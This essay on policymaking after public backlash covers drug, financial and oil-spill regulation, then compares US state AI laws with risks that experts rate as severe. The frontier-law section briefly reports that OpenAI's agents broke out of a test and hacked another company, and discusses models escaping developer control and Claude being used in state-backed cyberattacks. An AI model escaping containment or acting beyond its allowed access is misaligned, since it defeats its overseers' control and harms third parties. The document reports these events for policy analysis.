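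Their claim about lost lives builds on the economist Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), which found that companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with new chemical formulas each year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman modeled how many new drugs companies develop as the market grows, and tested the model on the years before the law. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year for the years after it, so he blamed the law for the whole decline.

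The fall in new drugs would do no harm if the missing drugs were useless. Peltzman reasoned that if companies had been misleading doctors, sales of a new drug should drop as doctors learned how well it worked. He found little difference between demand soon after a drug's introduction and demand four years later. By his estimate, the law saved patients about $100 million a year on ineffective drugs but cost them $350 to $450 million a year through fewer drugs, less information and weaker competition.

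At Senate hearings in 1973, FDA officials responded to Peltzman that the number of important new drugs had stayed roughly stable for 22 years and that only minor ones had disappeared. Peltzman later pointed out that this depended on the agency's own opinion of which drugs were important, and that an unpublished version of its list showed a significant fall. The officials also said, correctly, that the decline had begun before 1962, but Peltzman's model had already allowed for that.

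Senator Gaylord Nelson objected that doctors' purchases are a bad measure of a drug's value because doctors often prescribe badly. Later evidence partly supports him. The FDA reviewed about 3,400 products introduced between 1938 and 1962, when companies had to show only that a drug was safe, and by 1984 it had found nearly a third of them ineffective. Many of these were minor combinations of older drugs, so they may have made up a smaller share of spending.

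The best test of Peltzman's argument was the pharmacologist William Wardell's comparison of the United States with Britain, which had looser rules. America introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960 and 1961, but only 0.52 times as many from 1966 to 1971. This suggests that the law, or the FDA's way of applying it, roughly halved the flow of new drugs. Patients lost some good medicines but also avoided some bad ones, such as practolol, a British heart drug that Peltzman mentioned to the senators. It turned out to damage some patients' eyes, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s.

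The agency, rather than the law, caused part of the delay. Seidman reports that the FDA approved no new heart drugs between 1968 and 1972, when one very distrustful official had the power to block them. The agency then removed some of the bottlenecks, and by 1974 Wardell said it had improved markedly. Congress had helped create this caution. An FDA commissioner complained that congressional committees had often investigated the approval of a drug but never the failure to approve one. Victims of a bad drug can testify, but patients dying for lack of a good one usually don't know that it could save them.

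The trade-off became very large during the Covid pandemic. Mulligan (2022) argues that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. His working paper, *Peltzman Revisited*, adds that slow approval can push people towards treatments outside the FDA's control, a form of substitution harm. But the vaccines still went through controlled trials with tens of thousands of volunteers, which companies had come to expect under the 1962 law, so proof of effectiveness need not be slow. The 1938 law and the controls on trials were clear successes. The requirement to prove effectiveness has probably done good as well, but it burdened patients more than necessary in its first decade.

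### Should Congress write laws during a crisis?

Lawyers have argued about this most fiercely over financial regulation. The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding its debts, and the telephone company WorldCom admitted a huge accounting fraud the following June. About five weeks later, President George W. Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which only three members of Congress had opposed.

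In 2005 Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, called the Sarbanes-Oxley Act "quack corporate governance". She examined four of its main requirements, including a ban on auditors selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. Most of the existing research gave little reason to think these measures would prevent fraud, and Congress had largely ignored it. Advocates had been promoting several of the ideas for years and used the Enron scandal to pass them. Regulators had expected the rule on internal financial controls to cost an average company about $91,000 a year, but a survey of large companies in 2005 put the average first-year cost at over $4 million. Romano wants laws made in a crisis to expire after a few years unless Congress renews them.

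John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, replied in 2012 that without a crisis there would be no reform. Banks lobby all the time, and only a crash makes voters angry enough to outweigh that lobbying. The anger soon fades, and the banks win back much of what they lost, often while regulators are still writing the detailed rules. Putting an expiry date on a reform would make Congress vote again just when the public had stopped paying attention.

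Later events partly support Coffee's argument. In 2018 Congress loosened the supervision of medium-sized banks that it had tightened after the crash of 2008. Silicon Valley Bank, one of the banks that benefited, failed in March 2023, and the Federal Reserve said in its own review that weaker standards had made supervision less effective.

Crisis laws can also be well aimed. In May 2009, when banks were very unpopular, Congress restricted credit card fees. Sumit Agarwal and colleagues estimated that this saved cardholders $11.9 billion a year and found no sign that banks recovered the money through higher interest rates or lent less. The Federal Reserve had already adopted similar rules, so the law was less hasty than its date suggests. Coffee is more convincing about when reform can pass, but Romano is right that somebody should check whether the reform worked. A compulsory review that leaves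 the law in force would partly address both their concerns.

### The same shock, different rules

*Policy Shock*, the 2017 book by Balleisen and colleagues, compares how governments responded to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises. The same event can lead to very different rules in different countries. After Fukushima, for example, Germany closed its reactors while France kept nearly all of its own running.

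Oil rules varied just as much. In 1988, explosions and fire on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, investigated for two years, and the British government accepted all 106 of his recommendations. Operators, who had mostly followed detailed rules about equipment, now have to show a regulator how they will prevent a major accident on each platform and how the crew would survive one.

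The *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989, and pictures of dying seabirds were seen around the world. Americans were alarmed about tankers, and the following year Congress required new ones to have double hulls. Tsz Leung Yip and colleagues estimated in 2011 that a double hull reduces the oil spilled in a tanker accident by 62% on average, so the rule addressed a real cause of large spills.

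But the law did little to make drilling safer. In 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and releasing more than ten times as much oil as the *Exxon Valdez*. The year before, American regulators had proposed requiring offshore operators to adopt a safety-management system, a step towards the British approach. The industry objected, but regulators adopted the rule within six months of the explosion. The 1990 law worked against tanker spills, the hazard people had already seen, but it took another disaster to get action on drilling.

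### Scoring the four backlashes

The table applies the five questions to the main rules from the four backlashes. Several of the answers are judgements that reasonable people could dispute.

| Rule | Did the backlash shape the content? | Was the hazard among the largest? | Does it act on the cause? | Is total harm lower? | What does it leave alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US reactor safety rules after 1979 | Partly, but engineers supplied most of it | Yes | Yes | Probably | Some poor maintenance |
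| German reactor closures | Mostly the timing | Yes, among nuclear hazards | Yes | Probably not | Coal smoke |
| EU rules on GM crops (2001) | Made them stricter | Yes, on the evidence of the 1990s | Yes for unsafe proteins, partly for weedkillers | Probably not worldwide | The same weedkillers on exempt crops, and harm abroad |
| US law on drivers' records (1994) | Yes | Severe but rare | Partly | Unknown | Data brokers |
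| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Mostly protected an existing draft | Partly | Partly | Probably, by a little | State surveillance |
| US law on sex adverts (FOSTA-SESTA) | Yes | Yes | Poorly | Unknown | Incitement to violence |
| Australia's social media age limit | Yes | Plausibly | Partly | Not so far | The design of the feeds |

The cases do better in the column on the size of the hazard than in the columns after it. The public was usually worried about something that deserved worry, and the rules went wrong later, when lawmakers chose a remedy that missed the cause, ignored the substitutes or covered only the product in the news. The rules whose content came most directly from the backlash also have the fewest demonstrated benefits so far. But two of those three are about social media and the third has never been properly evaluated, so this could easily be a coincidence.

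### What do the successful rules have in common?

Good rules often followed an independent inquiry into the cause. Kemeny's commission investigated Three Mile Island, Cullen investigated Piper Alpha, and in 1937 chemists at the American Medical Association found the poison within days. Massachusetts banned vaping products before anyone knew what was making people ill, and left the likely source mostly untouched. One chapter of *Policy Shock* examines whether governments should appoint a new commission after each crisis or keep a permanent safety board, like the one that investigates American air crashes. A permanent board can start work before politicians have settled on a culprit.

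An inquiry is neither necessary nor enough, though. Congress passed the Clean Air Act without one. After Fukushima, Germany's reactor safety commission reported that the country's plants were better protected against flooding and power cuts than the Japanese ones, and the government closed them anyway.

It also seems to help if specialists have drafted a technical rule before the public starts paying attention, as they had for the drug law of 1938, the GDPR and the credit card law. Superfund was ready in advance too, but it paid for many clean-ups that prevented hardly any cancers. Most of the useful changes after Three Mile Island, by contrast, came from people who studied the accident afterwards.

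A rule may work better if it targets harmful conduct rather than a named technology. Europe's GM rules are the best example of targeting a technology, because they treat a GM crop and a conventional one differently even if a farmer sprays both with the same weedkiller. A duty to tell people that hackers have stolen their data applies to shops as much as to banks, and does not go out of date when the software changes. But FOSTA-SESTA also targeted conduct, and prosecutors hardly used it because older laws already covered most of what they needed. The 1938 drug law worked very well even though it applied to a category of product, "new drugs".

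Finally, rules should work better if officials can revise them as they learn more. The FDA sped up its approvals without a new law, whereas the EU took 25 years to change its treatment of crops that pose no unusual danger. But an industry can also use that flexibility to weaken a rule, as the failure of Silicon Valley Bank suggests. And some good rules have barely needed revision. The United States introduced federal deposit insurance in 1933, during a banking panic, and its basic promise to repay small savers hasn't changed since.

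These conditions are tentative because there are so few cases. Four yes-or-no conditions can combine in 16 ways, and this comparison covers about 15 rules, so most combinations have one example or none. That is too few to separate the effect of an inquiry from the effect of a ready draft. Anyone choosing the conditions also knows how the rules turned out, and may judge that a rule "acted on conduct" because it succeeded. A fairer test would fix the conditions first and then apply them to every law passed within, say, two years of a major accident. One group of researchers would score the conditions, and another would independently score the results.

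## Do AI laws so far match the harms that experts rate as most severe?

AI laws so far only partly match the harms that experts rate as most severe. Almost half of the AI laws that American states passed in 2025 dealt with deepfakes (realistic fake images, recordings or videos made with AI). Specialists in AI risk worry more about systems that could help someone build a weapon or launch a huge cyberattack, but far fewer laws deal with those. This looks like another case of regulation targeting visible risks. However, job losses, one of the harms Americans fear most, have led to hardly any laws, and sexual deepfakes hurt many people.

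### What worries the public

In an NBC News poll of registered voters in March 2026, 57% said the risks of AI outweigh its benefits. In polls about particular harms, people worry about many of them, and no single fear dominates. Reuters/Ipsos reported in August 2025 that 77% of Americans were concerned about people using AI to cause political chaos, 71% about AI putting too many people out of work permanently, and 61% about the electricity it needs. In a YouGov poll that year, 43% were concerned that AI might cause the end of the human race.

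Some of this worry has led people to vote against data centers, the warehouses of computers that run AI. Gallup found in March 2026 that about seven in ten Americans would oppose one in their area, more than would oppose a nuclear power station. That November, voters sided against data centers in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures that CNBC counted, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

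News coverage explains these fears only partly. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, used an AI model to sort the harms described in 16,312 articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Economic harms, such as job losses, appeared in about a quarter of the articles, existential threats in 7.2%, and environmental harms in only 1.9%. Coverage of data centers has probably grown a lot since then, but residents can also see a building site or a higher bill for themselves.

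### What worries specialists

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 specialists from 37 countries to compare 24 AI risks. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer the same questions over several rounds and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed them all. Each person rated only the risks they knew about, by dividing 100 points among five levels of severity. Someone who gave 20 points to the top level estimated a 20% chance that the risk would cause a catastrophe within five years.

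On average, the specialists put the chance of catastrophe from "dangerous capabilities" at 21.5% if companies and governments carry on as they are. They estimated that practical, cost-effective precautions would cut it to 12%. The category covers AI systems that could do mass harm, for example through deception or weapons design, whether because someone misuses them, they pursue the wrong goals or they fail by accident. The rest of the top five were cyberattacks and weapons, the concentration of power in whoever controls AI, competition that pushes developers to release unsafe systems, and false information.

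The 21.5% covers catastrophes of very different sizes, because the definition includes anything that causes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage on a similar scale to things like democracy. American regulators value preventing one death at roughly $13 million, so a $100 billion loss is equivalent to about 7,700 deaths. If every catastrophe the specialists imagined only just reached the financial threshold, the expected harm would be equivalent to about 330 deaths a year worldwide. If every one killed a million people, it would be 43,000 deaths a year, slightly more than die on American roads. Some of the catastrophes they had in mind were probably much worse than that.

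The specialists may also be too pessimistic. Some nominated themselves, and people who choose to study AI risk probably worry about it more than other AI researchers do. Saeri and colleagues note that experts on a subject often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled general forecasters do. Estimates from forecasting tournaments ranged from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but they were for far worse catastrophes, in one case 800 million deaths. The order of the top five also means little, since their average severity scores ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49 out of 5.

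Even specialists seem to give extra weight to visible risks. Saeri and colleagues asked all the specialists they surveyed to name their three biggest concerns, including risks outside their own field. "Overreliance and unsafe use", which includes emotional dependence on chatbots, came eighth. The specialists who knew most about it had ranked it only 20th for severity.

The public and experts share some concerns about AI. In 2024, the Pew Research Center asked American adults and AI experts the same questions. About two-thirds of each group were highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI, and 55% of each about biased decisions. The big difference was over jobs, which highly concerned 56% of the public but only 25% of the experts. However, Pew drew its experts from speakers at AI conferences. The risk specialists in the Delphi study gave inequality and unemployment an 11% chance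 of becoming catastrophic even with precautions, so on jobs they may be closer to the public than to Pew's experts.

### What states have passed

Of the 144 AI laws that states enacted in 2025, 67 dealt with deepfakes, according to MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*, a review by a company that tracks legislation. Another 27 imposed no requirements and did things such as setting up a study group. Only 28 placed specific duties on private companies that develop or use AI.

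In 2026 state legislators shifted their emphasis to chatbots. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) cites a New York University count of 109 state AI laws enacted by 1 July. Fourteen of them covered companion chatbots, which people talk to as they would to a friend or partner. States had also passed 28 laws on data centers, which the university counts separately. The chatbot total has since risen. *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026), a December statement from a technology trade group, says that California enacted several bills on chatbots and on digital replicas of real people. By comparison, legislators in only three states have passed safety laws for frontier models.

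Counts of AI laws vary widely with what they include. For 2023 to 2025, the Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* analyses 276 state laws, while the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage* lists 27. The first includes any law related to AI, even loosely, while the second includes only laws that affect companies developing or using AI. Gluck, Do and Rice (2025) explain in *The State of State AI* that the Forum excludes study groups, passing references to AI and changes to criminal law when it tracks bills. Many deepfake laws are changes to criminal law, so deepfake laws can be the most common kind in one count and almost absent from another.

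Even within a single topic, counts of AI laws depend on definitions. The New York University team found two states with companion chatbot laws in 2025, whereas the Forum found five with chatbot laws of any kind. One of the additional states was Maine, which requires businesses to tell customers they are dealing with a chatbot if they might mistake it for a person. Epstein Becker Green's *AI Legislation 2026 Legislative Wrap Up* (2026) names health care, not chatbots, as the most active field of 2026, but the law firm tracks only health care, employment and general consumer rules.

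### What federal documents cover

Federal policy is a useful comparison because much of it did not come from a backlash. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) covers 684 federal documents from January 2020 to January 2026, including laws, bills, executive orders and agency guidance. An AI model classified each document by whether it mentioned any of the same 24 risks and whether it described measures against them in detail.

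| Risk | Average chance of catastrophe within five years, according to specialists | Federal documents that mention it | Documents that treat it in detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 123 | 40 |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 21.0% | 112 | 48 |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 21 | 1 |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 251 | 41 |
| False information | 12.8% | 91 | 25 |

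Federal officials have addressed the severe risks. They mentioned dangerous capabilities about three times as often as toxic content, which appears in 38 documents. Of the documents that mention cyberattacks and weapons, 43% cover them in detail, one of the highest shares for any risk. The security of AI systems themselves was the risk mentioned most often, in 332 documents, but only 73 covered it in detail.

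The main gap is in slow and widespread harms. Only one of the 684 documents discusses the concentration of power in any detail, two discuss environmental harm, and seven discuss inequality and worse jobs. Hung and colleagues suggest that these harms may be neglected because they involve disputes about values and no one is clearly responsible for fixing them. Public anger is unlikely to be the main reason, because most of the documents had nothing to do with it.

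These numbers measure how much attention each harm gets, not how well people are protected from it. Many of the documents are bills that never became law, and the study excludes general laws that also apply to AI. It also counts all documents equally, so a section of a flood-forecasting law that sets up a research fellowship, with AI as one possible topic, counts as much as a major executive order.

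### Does anger explain the difference?

There are so many deepfake laws partly because US states write most criminal law, so banning something nationwide can take 50 separate laws. By contrast, a single California law can affect most of the world's frontier models, because several leading AI developers have their headquarters there. The 67 deepfake laws may therefore be one policy that many states copied, and the three frontier laws may matter more than one would expect from their number.

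Older laws also cover some of the harms that AI laws seem to neglect. Building a biological weapon has been a specific federal crime since 1990, and breaking into computers has been one since the 1980s. Competition law can stop some concentrations of power. By contrast, laws against sharing intimate photographs often did not cover fake ones, so legislators had a gap to fill. But the threat of prison is a poor defence against a catastrophe, because it does nothing for the victims if it fails and cannot deter an AI system that causes harm by accident.

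President Trump's executive order of December 2025 might explain the pattern instead. It threatened to challenge state AI laws in court and withhold federal money, but it spared laws on child safety and data center infrastructure. Brennen thinks this may have steered states towards those subjects. By July 2026, 29 states had passed AI laws, compared with 39 a year earlier, which suggests the threat had some effect.

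The order cannot explain everything, though. States passed almost all of the 67 deepfake laws of 2025 before it. The number of data center laws barely rose, from 27 in the first half of 2025 to 28 in the first half of 2026, although the newer ones are much stricter. Chatbot laws did multiply after the order, but in October 2025 Gluck and colleagues had already listed chatbots among the most common subjects of new laws.

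Public anger may also have influenced state laws partly through the exemptions in Trump's order. In July 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 against a ban on state AI laws, after critics said it would stop states from protecting children, so Trump had good reason to exempt the subjects that voters cared about most. The White House likewise supported child protection and limits on electricity price rises in its March 2026 guidelines for federal legislation, according to *Most States Are Regulating AI Despite President Trump's Opposition to State-Level Laws*.

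Jobs are the strongest counterexample to the idea that lawmakers simply follow public fear. In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) find little more than a Tennessee law that protects performers' voices from AI imitation, and they think broader legislation is unlikely soon. Connecticut has since required employers to disclose when AI contributes to layoffs. These are small responses to a fear that most Americans share, probably because nobody has a simple remedy for job losses. Deepfakes were easier to legislate against because they have a victim and a culprit, and legislators could copy existing laws on intimate photographs.

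Deepfake laws also meet little opposition, since most of them punish the person who makes or shares the image and impose no duties on AI companies. Broad rules against biased AI decisions did impose duties on companies, and they have had little success. Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead*, reports that governors vetoed or derailed earlier bills as too burdensome for the industry, after which legislators returned with narrower ones. Colorado heavily cut back its law on algorithmic discrimination in 2026. Yet the Delphi specialists thought that developers and governments were the most responsible for nearly every risk, and users much less so. Industry resistance probably explains this part of the mismatch better than public anger does.

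Lawmakers can also have good reasons to address a smaller harm first, for example if a law could prevent it at almost no cost. Saeri and colleagues did not ask how much it would cost to reduce each risk, and neither did the EPA staff who ranked environmental problems in 1987.

### Sexual deepfakes and election deepfakes

In October 2023 a classmate in Texas used AI to make nude images of 14-year-old Elliston Berry and other girls. Snapchat took nearly nine months to remove the images and did so only after Senator Ted Cruz's office intervened. Cruz then sponsored the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump signed in May 2025. Loeb & Loeb's *States Forging Ahead With New AI Laws Despite Federal Opposition* (2026) calls it the only major federal law directly about AI. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images, real or fake, without consent. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images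 within 48 hours of a valid request.

Berry's case was one of many. The child-protection group Thorn surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20, and about one in 17 teenagers said that someone had made a deepfake nude of them. If that is roughly right, there are over a million victims. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days around New Year 2026, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

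Some of the statistics are less solid. America's national centre for missing children received more than a million reports connected with AI in 2025, but the great majority came from Amazon, which had found abuse images in data it collected for training AI. That is alarming, but it does not mean that people used AI to make a million new images. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity whose analysts check such material, found 3,440 AI videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 the year before.

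Sexual deepfakes are therefore both a visible risk and a real one, even though they are very unlikely to kill a million people. The laws deal mainly with publication, which matters to victims because copies spread quickly, but they leave the apps that make the images largely alone. California has gone further with a law that makes services liable if they knowingly or recklessly help a deepfake pornography site operate (MultiState, *2025 Enacted AI Laws*, 2025). Nobody has yet shown how far any of these laws reduce abuse.

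Election deepfakes are a much weaker case. Over half the states have restricted them or required labels, according to Curl and Rozenshtein. But the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor examined 78 deepfakes from elections in 2024 and found that half were not meant to deceive. For the rest, they argued that people could have made similar fakes cheaply without AI. Federal courts have blocked the laws in Hawaii and California because those laws could suppress satire. Lawmakers prepared for an obvious threat, but the evidence so far suggests that it was small. A convincing fake released the night before a close election could still do serious damage.

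### Chatbots and teenagers

The alarm about chatbots began with individual deaths. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in 2024 after months of intense conversations with a character on the app Character.AI. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in 2025 after discussing suicide at length with ChatGPT, and both families sued.

These cases show that the danger is real, but they don't show how large it is. Common Sense Media, a group that reviews media for families, found in 2025 that 72% of American teenagers had tried AI companions. In October 2025 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said that in a given week about 0.15% of its users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million users, that was about 1.2 million people.

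Most of them might have been suicidal even without ChatGPT, since about 5% of American adults seriously consider suicide each year. Some may have told a chatbot what they would not have told anyone else, and a good reply could help them. But with so many people involved, even a small average effect would cause or prevent many deaths. That is a strong argument for regulating how chatbots respond to people in crisis, but a weaker one for keeping all teenagers from using chatbots.

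The new laws only partly address what went wrong. According to MultiState, California's 2025 law, which many other states have copied in part, requires companies to tell users that they are talking to a machine if they might think otherwise, remind children every three hours to take a break, and have a procedure for conversations about suicide. A reminder that the chatbot is not human probably does little for a teenager who already knows that. Crisis procedures address the cause more directly, but OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI has also admitted that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. A company could therefore have the required procedure and still sell a chatbot that fails during a crisis.

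Testing chatbots in long conversations before release would address that fault more directly. In July 2026 California's legislators were considering a bill that would make companies assess the risks of companion chatbots before releasing them. Most other bills focus on warnings, parental supervision and age checks. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. Republican bills tend to have stricter age checks, which may prove as easy to evade as Australia's have been on social media.

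### Data centers, bills and water

Voters are right that data centers can raise electricity bills. PJM runs the grid for about 67 million people from New Jersey to Illinois, and pays power stations to be available when demand is highest. Its independent monitor attributed $9.3 billion of these payments for the year starting in June 2025 to existing and expected data centers. That is nearly $140 per person, although businesses pay part of it.

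But more demand does not always raise prices. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that states where electricity use grew fastest between 2019 and 2024 tended to have smaller price increases, because more customers shared the fixed cost of the grid. A data center's effect on prices depends on whether the grid has spare capacity and who pays to expand it. Oklahoma's 2026 law therefore seems well aimed, because it makes utilities set separate rates for very large customers so that those customers cover the costs they create, even if they later leave.

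Water is usually a smaller problem. The same laboratory estimated that American data centers directly consumed about 17 billion gallons in 2023, roughly 0.1% of what public water systems supply, though the power stations that served them used considerably more. Data centers can still strain the water supply of a small, dry town. In The Dalles, Oregon, Google's data centers used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021. Idaho's new limits on where data centers can buy cooling water address this local problem without stopping construction.

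Air pollution may do more harm than either. Shaolei Ren and his colleagues estimated in 2024 that pollution linked to American data centers, mostly from generating their electricity, could cause 1,300 early deaths a year by 2030. Opponents mention air pollution, but few of the new state laws are about it. Brennen sorts these laws into protection for bill payers, new oversight, cuts in tax breaks, and temporary bans on construction. A local ban can send the data center to another town, where the electricity may come from coal. Germany's closure of its reactors had a similar flaw, because most of the resulting deaths came from the power sources that replaced them.

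The anger about data centers overlaps with what specialists fear. In the Delphi study, environmental harm was one of five risks that specialists gave a chance of catastrophe above 10% even with precautions. They were thinking partly of energy use and pressure on resources, but making Google pay its share of grid costs does not by itself reduce either.

### Is catastrophic risk overrated?

Narayanan and Kapoor think policymakers give catastrophic AI risk too much weight. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity did. Developers can release a new model quickly, but hospitals, banks and power companies take years to rely on it, especially where mistakes are dangerous. This delay leaves time to find and fix problems.

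They also doubt that developers can prevent misuse by making models safer. A request for a marketing email doesn't show whether it came from a company or a fraudster. The best place to stop the fraud is the email filter, and for a biological weapon it may be the laboratory that sells the materials. They would therefore rather strengthen these defences than restrict models.

Narayanan and Kapoor also have a more basic objection, that numbers like 21.5% are guesses and governments should not base policy on them. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from physics. Nobody has a record of earlier AI catastrophes or a theory that predicts them.

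That is a good reason to doubt the precision of the Delphi specialists' 21.5% estimate, but not to treat the risk as zero. If they were a hundred times too pessimistic, and the true chance of an AI disaster that kills a million people were 0.215% over five years, the expected harm would still be 430 deaths a year, which would justify some inexpensive precautions. The lack of evidence that makes the estimate unreliable also makes it hard to be confident that the chance is tiny.

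The argument from slow adoption is also weaker for deliberate attacks, because criminals and hostile governments can start using a new model without waiting for a safety review. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that hackers backed by the Chinese state had used its model Claude against about 30 organisations, with the AI carrying out most of the work. They succeeded in only a few cases, and the damage was far from catastrophic. Brennen notes that the Trump administration, which opposes state rules on frontier models, has restricted or delayed the release of some of these models on national security grounds.

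Narayanan and Kapoor are more persuasive about the side effects of strict rules. If governments allowed only a few approved companies to build powerful models, those companies would gain a great deal of power, and concentrated power is another of the five risks the specialists rated most severe. Narayanan and Kapoor's proposals include better incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, which many people who fear a catastrophe also want.

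Some critics make a different complaint, that talk of catastrophe distracts people from harms already happening. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in 2025 with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential threats made people more worried about those threats, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and false information, which remained their greater concern. Legislators have limited time, so one bill can still crowd out another, but California's governor signed the state's frontier safety law and its companion chatbot law within two weeks of each other.

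## Do the frontier AI safety laws address the hazards of frontier models?

California, New York and Illinois have passed safety laws for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The laws address severe hazards: help with making weapons, large cyberattacks, and models that escape their developer's control. But they mostly require companies to publish a safety plan and follow it. When OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in the summer of 2026 and hacked another company, California officials decided that the state's law did not require OpenAI to report it.

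### Specialists wrote them, and lobbyists cut them down

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced the first of these bills, SB 1047, in February 2024. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, it would have required developers to hire outside auditors every year, keep a way to shut their models down, and assess whether the models could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure. Eight California members of Congress told Governor Gavin Newsom that the concerns behind the bill were "hypothetical". Newsom vetoed it that September, arguing that it covered only the largest models while smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

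Newsom then asked a group of academics to study the problem. Their report of June 2025 recommended more public disclosure, protection for whistleblowers, incident reporting and outside evaluation. As one warning, they cited tobacco companies, which had known about the dangers of smoking and hidden the evidence. Wiener's second bill, SB 53, followed much of this advice but left out the first bill's audits and shutdown requirement. Newsom signed it in September 2025.

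*California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that industry lobbying had weakened the bill by then. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and let companies withhold their risk assessments of internal models from the public.

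Legislators weakened New York's bill even more. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act they passed in June 2025 would have barred a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm (Willkie, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and signed it only after legislators agreed to change it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended version drops the ban. It requires the same safety plans and model reports as California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

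Illinois went further than either state by adding yearly outside audits. Its bill passed the House 110 to 0, and OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. The trade group TechNet still disputes the audits (ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026)).

On the first of the five questions, public anger contributed very little to the content of these laws. SB 53's official sponsors were three advocacy groups, Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, and no accident preceded it. Anger may have made the Illinois vote easier, since hostility to AI had grown a lot by 2026. Governor JB Pritzker used a populist argument, saying in remarks published by the Springfield Business Journal that many in Washington were "captive to special interests that profit from the industry having no regulation", although two of the industry's leading companies supported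 the bill. He signed it on 6 July 2026, ten days before anyone outside the companies involved heard about the hack.

### Which models and which harms

The three laws share their main definitions. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 calculations, including any later fine-tuning. A supercomputer doing a billion billion calculations a second would need about three years to do that many. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

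A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
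- escaped the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that is already public and anything the federal government does lawfully. It also leaves out harms that build up gradually. If AI agents committed a thousand unconnected frauds of $2 million each, the total loss would be twice the threshold, but no single fraud would come near it.

The laws use the number of calculations in training to decide which models they cover, much as Europe's GM rules use the breeding method to decide which plants they cover. The AI laws have a better reason for doing this, because a developer knows roughly how much computing power it will use before it starts, but nobody can be sure what a model will be able to do until it exists. Once a model is covered, the developer's duties mostly concern the model's abilities. But developers keep learning to get the same performance from less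 computing, so a dangerous model may one day fall below the threshold. The preamble to SB 53, available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), acknowledges that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future. From January 2027 a state department must review the law's definitions every year, but it can only recommend changes.

### What companies have to do

A large developer must publish a safety plan, which the laws call a frontier AI framework. The plan explains how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, what it does then, how it protects the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run a copy), and how it handles risks from using its models internally. The company must follow its plan and, whenever it releases a new model, summarise its risk assessments. It must also send the state a confidential summary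 of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

The laws prohibit companies from misleading the public about catastrophic risks. California and Illinois also prohibit them from punishing employees who report such risks, but New York's law has no such protection. The laws otherwise differ mainly in timing and enforcement.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan required from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
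| Time allowed to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, from January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

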